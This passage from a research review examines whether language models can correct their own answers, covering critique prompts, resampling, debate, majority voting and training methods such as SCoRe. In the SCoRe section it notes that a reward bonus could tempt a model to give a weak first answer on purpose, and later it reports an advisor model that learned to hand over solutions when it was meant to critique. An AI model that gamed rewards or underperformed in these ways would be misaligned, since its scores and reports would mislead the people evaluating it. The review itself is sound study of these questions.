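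This helped all three models. GPT-4o's damage rate fell from 11.3 to 6.0 percent, and its second answers were only half a point less accurate than its first. GPT-3.5's damage rate fell from 34.0 to 23.1 percent and Llama 3.1's from 58.8 to 52.8 percent, but their accuracy still dropped by 7.2 and 17.2 points, respectively. The position of the question can therefore explain most of GPT-4o's accuracy loss but only a small part of Llama's.

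### A few examples of keeping the answer

The researchers also fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on conversations in which the model had abandoned a right answer, after replacing the second answer with the right one. Ten such conversations for the GPT models and four for Llama cut the damage rate on BoolQ to zero. So few examples can't have taught the models much about the subjects of the questions, which supports the view that the damage came from a habit of changing answers when challenged.

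Every training example showed the model keeping its answer, so the models may have learned never to change. With no damage, any gain in accuracy has to come from repairs, so the new repair rates can be calculated from the published accuracies. Llama's repair rate fell from 68 percent to about 2 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 52 percent to about 6 percent. GPT-4o did better, still repairing roughly a quarter of its wrong answers. Laban and colleagues had warned that a model that never changes its answer would show no loss in their experiment but would be of little use to people who point out real mistakes.

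The training on yes-or-no questions also carried over to other tasks. On programming problems, GPT-4o's accuracy after revision rose from 72.6 to 82.6 percent, above its first-answer score of 79.4 percent. On chores in a simulated household, its completion rate after revision barely rose, from 14.2 to 14.9 percent, compared with 35.1 percent on its first attempt.

Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns in failures on these longer tasks, which they compare to human biases:

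- *Overthinking*: the model keeps planning and doesn't act. In failed runs, o1-mini wrote an average of 15.4 thoughts, compared with 5.3 in normal ones.
- *Cognitive overload*: the model loses track of details in a long prompt, such as the exact form of a command.
- *Perfectionism*: the model tries to improve on something that already worked. Having put two pillows on a sofa one at a time, it tries to pick up both at once, which the simulation doesn't allow.

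These labels describe the failures better than they explain them. Overthinking may be a result of failure as well as a cause, because a model that is stuck will keep writing thoughts. The household prompt also pushed the model to change its answer. The researchers had removed a sentence telling the model that it had failed, but the prompt still asked for a new plan based on actions "that you should have taken". After this review, the number of chores o1-mini completed fell from 13 to 2 out of 134.

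All of these experiments took place before mid-February 2025. When Zhang and colleagues later tried a few questions by hand on an updated GPT-4o, it abandoned fewer right answers and seemed less likely to change its answers. More recent results differ between models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, revision still lowered accuracy on BoolQ for most models, but the larger Qwen3.5 models that Chen and colleagues tested rarely changed an answer.

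### What neutral wording fixes

If the prompt causes the damage, a neutral prompt should prevent it. Liu and colleagues tested this with four models on six benchmarks at temperature 0. They compared the "find problems" prompts used by Huang and colleagues with two alternatives. In the first, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and, if not, where the logic went wrong. In the second, they avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect" and asked the model to verify that it had given the most appropriate answer, then to answer the original question instead of improving its previous answer.

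With the neutral prompt, average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points for all four models. With the "find problems" prompt, it fell by 5.8 points for GPT-3.5, 8.6 for GPT-4-Turbo and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B gained 0.8 points even with that prompt, so not every model is sensitive to the wording.

The numbers of changed answers show where the difference comes from:

| Model and benchmark | Questions | "Find problems": spoiled, repaired | "Is it correct?": spoiled, repaired | Neutral: spoiled, repaired |
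|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 149, 32 | 57, 16 | 11, 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 200 | 16, 16 | 1, 8 | 0, 7 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 1,319 | 9, 17 | 0, 7 | 0, 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 200 | 14, 4 | 10, 5 | 2, 3 |

Neutral wording prevented nearly all of the changes from correct to incorrect answers, but it also prevented many of the corrections. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the "find problems" prompt gave a larger net gain than the neutral prompt, eight answers instead of four.

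The gains with neutral wording are also uneven across datasets. GPT-3.5's average improvement amounts to 38 more correct answers out of about 3,500. Of these, 16 came from the 100 HotpotQA questions and 11 from a set of 197 questions about sport. It gained only five on CommonSenseQA and GSM8K, which together have more than 2,500 questions.

Liu and colleagues report larger gains for two Qwen2.5 models, but the prompt's wording can't be the main reason. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 74.5 percent to 88.6 percent with the neutral prompt and to 86.2 percent with the "find problems" prompt. Its first-answer score was also more than ten points below the 3-billion-parameter model's, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability lowered it.

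The wording of the prompt affected the results more than temperature did. With the neutral prompt on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed 11 right answers to wrong ones at temperature 0 and 50 at temperature 1, while the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 12 to 27. With the "find problems" prompt, its accuracy fell by 7.6 points at temperature 0 and 8.8 at temperature 1, so most of that loss did not depend on random sampling.

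Prompts that push the model to change its answer can explain why right answers turn wrong, but not why so many wrong answers stay wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected only 12 of its 294 errors on CommonSenseQA and four of 295 on GSM8K when a neutrally worded prompt let it keep or change each answer. Telling the model to keep answers it is confident in can preserve right answers, but it doesn't help the model find better ones.

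GPT-3.5 could correct some of its remaining errors when pushed. Compared with the neutral prompt, the "find problems" prompt made it change another 15 percent of its right answers on CommonSenseQA and another 16 percent of its wrong ones. The model changed 46 more wrong answers and corrected 20 more, whereas random guesses among the other four options would have corrected about 12. But the prompt also pushed it to change right answers, and it had about three times as many of those as wrong ones.

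## Revision as another random draw

The explanation of self-correction that gives the critique the least credit is that a revised answer is roughly a new sample. Some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong, regardless of the critique. Tao and colleagues favor this explanation for questions with a few fixed options. If random guesses would have corrected some of the same answers, the critique may not be what corrected them.

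The natural test is to compare revision with resampling, in which the model answers the same question again without seeing its earlier answer.

### What a second draw does to accuracy

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If its second answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, it is also correct with probability p, so expected accuracy stays the same. The chance that the first answer is wrong and the second is right, (1 − p) · p, equals the chance that the first is right and the second is wrong, p · (1 − p). At p = 0.8, each happens 16 percent of the time.

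A new draw lowers accuracy if the first answer was both the most probable one and correct. If that answer has a probability of 0.8, replacing it with a sample at temperature 1 introduces a 20 percent chance of error. If the most probable answer is wrong, replacing it with a new sample can only help.

Greedy decoding often finds the most probable answer, so a random revision of a greedy answer could make it worse for this reason alone. The effect seems to be small. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared greedy answers with single samples at temperature 0.7, using three small Qwen2.5 models and two sets of maths problems. The greedy answers ranged from 1.5 points worse to 5.7 points better, and only the largest difference was statistically significant.

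Extra draws become useful when all of them count toward the final answer. Self-consistency draws several independent answers and returns the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 65 percent of the time with three draws, 73 percent with nine and 85 percent with 25. With more options, voting can work even if the right answer comes up less than half the time, as long as it is still the most common answer. If a wrong answer is more common, voting lowers accuracy. When the model is right 30 percent of the time on a question with two options, a vote over nine draws is right only 10 percent of the time.

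Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version. Let K be the number of possible answers, N the number of draws, and Δ the gap in probability between the right answer and the most common wrong one. If the right answer is the most probable and N is greater than K/Δ², then

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N · (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The bound approaches 1 as N grows, however small the gap. With four options and a gap of 0.2, it applies only above 100 draws, although a second version of the theorem covers fewer draws. A self-critique loop gets none of this benefit because it keeps only the latest answer.

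### Accuracy over many rounds

The accounting for one round of revision also predicts what happens if the model goes on revising. Let a be the initial accuracy and aₜ the accuracy after t rounds. If the damage rate d and the repair rate r stay the same in every round, then

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − d) + (1 − aₜ)r = r + α · aₜ, where α = 1 − d − r

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a value U that satisfies U = r + αU, which gives

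U = r / (r + d)

Subtracting the equation for U from the one for aₜ₊₁ leaves aₜ₊₁ − U = α(aₜ − U). Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by α, and after t rounds

aₜ = U − αᵗ(U − a)

With the rates from the first section, the formula predicts that Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K will rise from 71.0 percent towards a limit of 84.4, reaching 81.5 after two rounds and 83.0 after three. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6 percent, above its limit of 88.2, so its predicted accuracy falls to 91.1 after two rounds and 90.3 after three.

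*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, which derives this result, tested it over five rounds on various combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The revision prompt repeated the question, with the previous answer still in context. Accuracy curves calculated from a single round closely matched the measured ones. The researchers also supplied first answers that set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and its accuracy always converged to the same value. When they used "Are you sure?" as the prompt on GSM8K, the model's accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

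If the model revises only the answers that an answer key marks wrong, revision can't make a right answer wrong (d = 0). As long as each revision has the same nonzero chance of fixing a wrong answer, the model will eventually get every question right (U = 1).

### How resampling can look like skill

Independent redraws can produce a high repair rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a model can recognise and fix its mistakes. For example, a model might take a test with two questions, one that it answers correctly with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.3. It answers each question 100 times, then replaces every answer with a new one written without seeing the first.

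On average, 120 of the 200 first answers are right, 90 on the easy question and 30 on the hard one. The second answer is also right in 81 of those 90 cases and 9 of those 30, so the model appears to keep 75 percent of its right answers. The other 80 first answers are wrong, 10 on the easy question and 70 on the hard one. The second answer is right in 9 of those 10 cases and 21 of those 70, so the model appears to correct 37.5 percent of its errors. Accuracy after revision is still 120 out of 200, or 60 percent.

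The model seems to treat right and wrong answers differently because most of its right answers are on the easy question. Its rates give U = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, so the recursion correctly predicts no change. They also give α = 0.375, as if the second answer depended on the first. For each question taken separately, α is zero. With independent redraws, the pooled figure measures only how much the questions differ in difficulty:

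α = (variance of p across questions) / (a(1 − a))

Here, resampling alone would give a repair rate of 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375. So a repair rate is evidence of skill only if it is higher than resampling would achieve on the same questions.

A variance can't be negative, so independent redraws can't produce a negative α. This rules out pure resampling for Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ, where second answers were right more often after a wrong first answer than after a right one. GPT-3.5 sampled at temperature 1 in every round on CommonSenseQA, so redraws from the same distribution should have left its accuracy about the same, but its accuracy halved. Resampling also can't explain the gains on satisfiability problems, because those models ran at temperature 0, where asking the same question again normally returns the same answer.

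Resampling therefore can't be a complete explanation. These cases are still consistent with the weaker claim that critique and revision help less than using the same amount of computation to generate new samples.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A loop of answer, critique and revision uses at least three calls to the model. If it beats a single answer, the extra computation may explain the improvement. A matched-compute baseline controls for this by giving another method the same number of calls or tokens.

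Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5, two rounds of debate and the full GSM8K test set. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time.

| Responses per question | Debate (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (before any debate) | 82.5 |
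| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate between copies of a model clearly beat a single answer, but a vote over three answers, taken before the copies had read each other's answers, gave nearly all of that gain. With nine responses each, voting beat debate by more than five points. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is a way of making several answers consistent, with the model deciding the result instead of a vote count.

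Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to show why debate might add nothing. In their model, each copy holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After receiving the others' answers, it adds one to the weight of an answer for each copy that gave it. Suppose a copy has weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and receives five answers that are each right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five are right, so its expected weights become 9 and 6, and its expected probability of giving the right answer is still 0.6. They prove that this holds in every round, provided that the copies whose answers it receives have, on average, the same probability of being right as it does. This makes the probability a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall in a given debate but its expected value stays the same.

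The proof assumes that copies of the model count one another's answers and ignore the arguments for them. Anyone who thinks critique works will reject that assumption, because the point of reading an argument is to judge whether it is sound. So the theorem shows what happens when the copies can't judge arguments, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

In the main experiments, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B debated questions from seven benchmarks. The copies' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Voting on the first answers scored 76.9 percent on average for Qwen and 72.4 for Llama, while the best form of debate scored 73.8 and 69.9 and used more computation. Debate beat voting on some benchmarks, such as medical questions, where every form of debate scored one to two points higher than voting for Qwen.

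On arithmetic, debate did worse than a neutral process would. A vote over Qwen's first answers was right 99 percent of the time, but after three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, the vote was right only 67 percent of the time, below the 81.4 percent that a single copy scored alone. When the researchers used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds of debate rose from about 71 to 83 percent.

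Mirzaei ran a stricter version of the comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For each method, Mirzaei counted all the tokens the model generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

Three of the methods had the model inspect its own work. *Self-Refine* criticised and rewrote an answer three times. A "forced" version of *Reflexion* always reflected and retried three times. In Best-of-N, the model drew eight solutions and picked the one it judged best. These methods scored below voting in all 18 comparisons. Ten of the differences were significant after correction for the number of methods tested in each setting, and two after correction across all 36 comparisons in the study. Mirzaei grouped these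 three methods together only after seeing the results, so the count of 18 is descriptive and not a planned test.

The second and third columns below compare two ways of choosing from the same eight solutions. The last two columns give the gap between rewriting and voting when both use the same number of tokens.

| Model and problems | Model picks (%) | Majority vote (%) | *Self-Refine* against voting (points) | Forced *Reflexion* against voting (points) |
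|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −6.3 | −9.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | −4.7 | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −6.3 | −10.1 |

At 7B, picking was almost as accurate as voting, and the remaining gaps were small enough to be chance, but rewriting was still less accurate. Picking improved mostly because the model agreed with the vote more often. On GSM8K, the model's choice differed from the majority answer on 30 questions at 1.5B and only eight at 7B. When they differed and one of them was right, the model's choice was the right one no more than a third of the time in any setting.

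In five of the six settings, *Self-Refine* scored exactly the same as a single greedy answer, so its losses to voting there don't mean that rewriting lowered accuracy. It used roughly five times as many tokens as the single answer, and voting would have gained several points with those tokens. Forced *Reflexion* matched the single answer in one setting and fell below it in the other five, by up to four points.

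The MATH-500 figures are also affected by a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off some solutions before the answer. This hurts a method that depends on one solution more than a vote. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 problems on which every method had produced a readable answer, the 7B model's picks beat a vote using the same compute by 2.7 points, and *Self-Refine*'s deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. But dropping the cut-off solutions also removes many of the hardest problems, so neither analysis is clearly right.

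In its original form, *Reflexion* asks the model whether its answer is correct and retries only if the model answers no. The 1.5B model approved all 300 of its answers, so the method was reduced to a single answer followed by a short check. *Reflexion* scored better than the forced version there for that reason, and the benchmark score alone would not show that it never revised an answer. The 3B model approved its first answer on 77 percent of GSM8K problems and 31 percent of MATH-500 problems.

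Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. Ten different summaries have no majority, and Mirzaei notes that self-criticism may well beat the weaker alternatives for such tasks.

### Retries that copy the first attempt

A revision can be worse than a fresh draw if the model sticks too closely to what it has already written. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this on 378 short Python tasks from a benchmark called MBPP+. Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote one program for each task with greedy decoding. If the program failed its tests, the model had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8 under one of four conditions:

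- The model saw only the original task.
- It saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- It saw the failed program and the test output, including the failing input and the expected result.
- It saw the same material and had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

The second condition works like a placebo because it looks like feedback but contains no details about the error. The table gives the share of tasks solved after all retries.

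| Model | First program (%) | Task only (%) | Program and notice (%) | Program and test output (%) | Program, test output and diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output seems to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over its first program, but that score is 6.1 points lower than with blind retries. Compared with the bare notice, test output made no significant difference at any model size. At 7B, no other condition differed significantly from blind retries, although retries with a diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

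Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When models saw their failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent of blind retries. Writing a diagnosis first reduced the copying by about a third. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs from other tasks made no significant difference. The penalty also appeared in models from another developer, DeepSeek.

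The penalty was larger for models whose first programs were weaker, with a correlation of 0.96 across six model configurations. Verma concludes that anchoring does more harm when the first attempt is worse. Part of this pattern arises because a weaker model has more failed tasks on which to lose ground. DeepSeek's 1.3B model lost 13.8 points and Qwen's 3B model lost 6.9, but each lost about 17 points per 100 tasks it had failed at first. Qwen's 7B model lost between six and seven points per 100 such tasks, so the penalty still shrinks for the strongest model, though less steeply than in the raw figures.

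None of the four conditions is intrinsic self-correction, because a failed test triggered every retry, including the blind ones, and a notice of failure is information from outside the model. The result may not fully carry over to an ordinary self-critique loop, where the model also revises right answers. Copying a program known to be wrong wastes the attempt, but copying a right answer during self-critique protects it. Anchoring should therefore lower the damage rate as well as the repair rate, and for a model that is usually right, the reduction in damage may outweigh the lost repairs.

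### Answers that the scorer could not read

A revision can score higher than the first response even when its answer is no better. Benchmark programs look for the answer in a set place, such as after a marker at the end, and count a response as wrong if they find nothing there. A first response may contain the right reasoning but run out of tokens before the marker. If a shorter revision then reaches the marker, the model appears to have corrected itself. The model can also appear to have spoiled a right answer when only the revision was cut off.

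Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy accordingly:

change = net gain among answers readable both times + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

Only the first term can show that the model changed its answer for the better. The researchers measured all three terms in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, mostly with Qwen3.5 models. In the 12 combinations where at least 5 percent of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability usually had a larger effect than real changes of answer.

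Changing the prompts could even reverse the result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points with an early set of prompts that often left answers cut off. With the repaired prompts, it gained 8.0 points.

The model might have changed its answer during revision even when its first answer was unreadable. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both responses and made the model add a final answer to each, allowing only valid option letters or digits, so that every answer was readable.

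| Model and task | Change as first scored (points) | Change among answers readable both times | Change after forcing readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 |
| 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| 4B, CommonSenseQA | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 2B, ARC (school science) | −2.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

In the eight combinations where unreadable answers were most common, this step removed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the original score and the change among readable answers. The remaining gains of about five points on MMLU may be real, or the request for a final answer may have prompted a little new thinking.

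Some effects were clearly real. Among readable answers, the 4B and 9B models improved slightly on short trivia questions, and the two smallest models lost two to five points in five of six tests.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, appeared to gain up to 27.5 points, but showed no net change among readable answers in any of five tests. However, four of those tests had too many unreadable answers to meet the researchers' standard for inclusion.

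Chen and colleagues did not rescore the 2023 answers, so their results don't show how much of the original failure was due to format. At least some of it was not, because GPT-3.5 changed the answer itself, from "puncture wound" to "competition".

### When to revise and when to start again

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses a single budget for both revising and resampling. It samples four solutions and revises each with greedy decoding. If a revision is identical to its input, repeating the request would give the same result, so the method stops revising that solution and samples a new one instead. When the budget runs out, it takes a majority vote over all the solutions.

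With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method tied with pure voting on three of five harder maths benchmarks at equal computation and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. About half of first revisions changed nothing. Revision added at most 2.5 points to the accuracy of the first four solutions, while the new samples that replaced finished ones added between 3 and 6 points. The method's main advantage over voting was speed. On a set of MATH500 problems, it reached the same accuracy in a median of 79 seconds per question instead of 177, because a program can check unchanged text in parallel.

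Another version in the study sampled its revisions at random and kept revising until the budget ran out. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.3 to 59.0 percent as the budget grew. It changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and each extra round added to the loss. The recursion would predict this decline for a model whose accuracy starts above its limit.

Bilal and colleagues then examined what determines whether part of the budget should go to revision. They define net repair as the share of revisions that turn a wrong answer right minus the share that turn a right answer wrong. Across models and benchmarks, net repair correlated at 0.76 with the method's advantage over voting. The method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when net repair was above 0.25%, but trailed it by 8.7 points when net repair was negative. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, voting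 did better for every model tested, by up to 20.4 points.

The method's two largest wins, of 7.0 and 14.5 points with the small model Gemma-4-E4B, were also due to unreadable answers. Only about 40 percent of the model's samples ended with an answer in the required box, compared with nearly all of its revisions.

Most of the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and small models are poor judges of their own work. The case for resampling may be weaker for larger models, as two results suggest: models pick answers better at 7B than at 1.5B, and seeing a failed program hurts them less as they grow. Satisfiability problems would be a good place to test whether revision can beat voting, because models repair far more answers than they spoil on them.

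## What training models to correct themselves reveals

In most of the experiments so far, models had not been trained to revise their answers. Training them to do so gives another way to test the explanations. Suppose a model practises revising its own answers, and the only feedback it gets is whether each answer was right. If it then corrects itself better on new problems, missing knowledge can't have been the whole cause of its earlier failures, because the training taught it no facts about those problems.

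### SCoRe

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a model to correct its own answers, using a method called SCoRe. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here an answer scored 1 if it matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths and tested it on 500 other problems, where it had no access to the key.

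The first two methods train the model to imitate successful corrections. STaR trains only on conversations in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem and presents the second as a correction of the first. The table converts the published figures, which are shares of all problems, into damage and repair rates.

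| Training | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
| None, with *Self-Refine* prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| STaR, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
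| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the models learned not to change their answers. After either kind of imitation, the second answer was often identical to the first. When the training data also included examples of answers left unchanged, the Pair-SFT model corrected no wrong answers and made no right ones wrong.

The other problem with Pair-SFT is that the errors in its examples came from an earlier version of the model. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the answers it was now writing. The same thing happened with code. A Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8 percent of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6 percent. But when the two models revised their own programs on HumanEval, accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent with Pair-SFT and rose from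 52.4 to 64.6 percent with SCoRe.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its current errors, but the model may still not learn to correct them. It can earn the full reward for its second answer by getting the first one right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for its second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model:

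maximise the average of r₂ − β · KL(new first answers ‖ original first answers)

Here r₂ is the score of the second answer, KL measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. Since the first answers can hardly change, the model can raise its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

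bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

With this bonus, the reward for a second answer is 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The paper recommends an α above 1, which makes the total reward for a wrong answer followed by a right one higher than for two right answers. A model might therefore get more reward by deliberately giving a weak first answer. There is no sign of this in maths, where first-answer accuracy rose by more than seven points. Leaving out the first stage of training cut the gain from revision from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6.

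Most of the improvement in maths came from spoiling fewer correct answers. Out of 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 correct ones, while the trained model corrected 29 and spoiled seven. The six extra corrections could easily be chance. The review prompt also began by suggesting that "there might be an error in the solution above". With the prompts from *Self-Refine*, the untrained model's accuracy fell by one percentage point instead of eleven. Much of SCoRe's benefit in maths may therefore have come from teaching the model to resist a leading prompt.

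The programming result is better evidence that training can improve repair. Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 13 of its 76 failed HumanEval programs before SCoRe training and 25 of 78 afterward. The training used a different set of Python tasks.

SCoRe also beat majority voting, which untrained revision usually fails to do. A majority vote over 32 solutions per maths problem gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while drawing 16 solutions and revising each one once gained 10.5. Revision would not have beaten the vote if it had only produced another random draw.

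### Why a model's own errors are harder

Teaching correction by planting errors in correct solutions would take less work, because nobody has to score the model's own attempts. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this on three small models in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training examples, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones and followed each wrong step with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step.

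The models learned to catch planted errors but often missed natural ones, which the researchers took from copies of the models trained on the same tasks without planted errors. In Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model noticed 94 percent of planted errors and 8 percent of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83 percent of planted errors and 20 percent of natural ones. Qwen noticed 78 percent of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40 percent. In a quarter of its failures there, it repeated the same wrong step.

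The planted errors were realistic. For at least 95 percent of a sample of natural multiplication errors, the program that planted errors produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. Planted and natural errors probably differ in where they fall. A model makes natural errors where it judges the wrong step to be correct, while the program also plants errors in steps the model would have had no trouble with. This is the shared-error explanation applied to a single step, and it is a reason to train a model on its own attempts.

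### Training one model to solve and to review

SCoRe covered only one round of revision, on models that Google has since replaced, and later methods drop some of its components. In *PAG* (2025), one model alternates between solving a problem and judging its own solution, and revises only after judging it wrong. This method doesn't need SCoRe's separate first stage. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains a model to write critiques of solutions, then uses reinforcement learning. *ReCrit* (2026) extends the idea behind SCoRe's bonus with separate rewards for correcting a wrong answer, keeping a right one, spoiling a right one and leaving a wrong one wrong. It also randomly varies whether the feedback opposes the model's answer, supports it or is neutral, so simply following the feedback is a poor strategy.

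Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTwice*, found that a plain right-or-wrong reward can be enough. Their method alternates two training steps. In the first, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a weight of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

so that a right solution counts for more when most of the others are wrong. In the second step, the model reviews one of those solutions, picked at random, and the same formula scores the revisions. The review prompt doesn't reveal whether the solution was right.

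The next table gives averages over five sets of maths problems. The score is the chance that at least one of four answers is right.

| Model | Training | Before review (%) | After review (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0 | 64.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Solving only | 62.2 | 67.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Solving and reviewing | 65.6 | 71.9 | 6.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | None | 58.7 | 63.4 | 4.7 |
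| OLMo3-7B | Solving only | 62.5 | 66.1 | 3.6 |
| OLMo3-7B | Solving and reviewing | 64.2 | 69.4 | 5.1 |

Joint training improved the model's first answers more than it improved its ability to revise them. The untrained Qwen model gained more points from a review than the jointly trained one, but it also had more room to improve. Both models achieved about 18 percent of their possible improvement, compared with 14 percent for the model trained only to solve problems.

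The score partly hides damage because a model needs only one right answer out of four. When damage was measured directly on the training problems, the jointly trained model's rate fell to nearly zero in the second half of training, while the rate for solving-only training stayed more than five times as high. In some of the repairs Jiao and colleagues describe, the review simply completed a first solution that was promising but unfinished.

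A critic trained on outcomes may also learn to solve problems instead of critiquing answers. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a small model earned a reward when its advice led another model to the right answer. On maths problems, after a few hundred training steps, it increasingly wrote out solutions for the other model to copy. A rise in accuracy after such training may therefore come from better solving, with no improvement in checking.

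### Checking inside one long answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 check and revise their work in a long chain of thought before they give an answer. Developers train them mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without a separate review step.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues tested whether models need such training to correct themselves. They had seven models, of which only QwQ and R1 were reasoning models, write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error in that text, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping an operator, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it were its own.

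| Model | GSM8K, no error (%) | GSM8K, planted error (%) | MATH-500, no error (%) | MATH-500, planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
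| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The two large ordinary models recovered from many of the planted errors and came close to QwQ on MATH-500. Silver and colleagues conclude that strong models already have some ability to correct themselves and that reasoning training amplifies it. They also warn that their planted errors may be easy to spot. In one example, the problem sets overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the planted text uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 detected this conflict, which only required comparing the text with the question.

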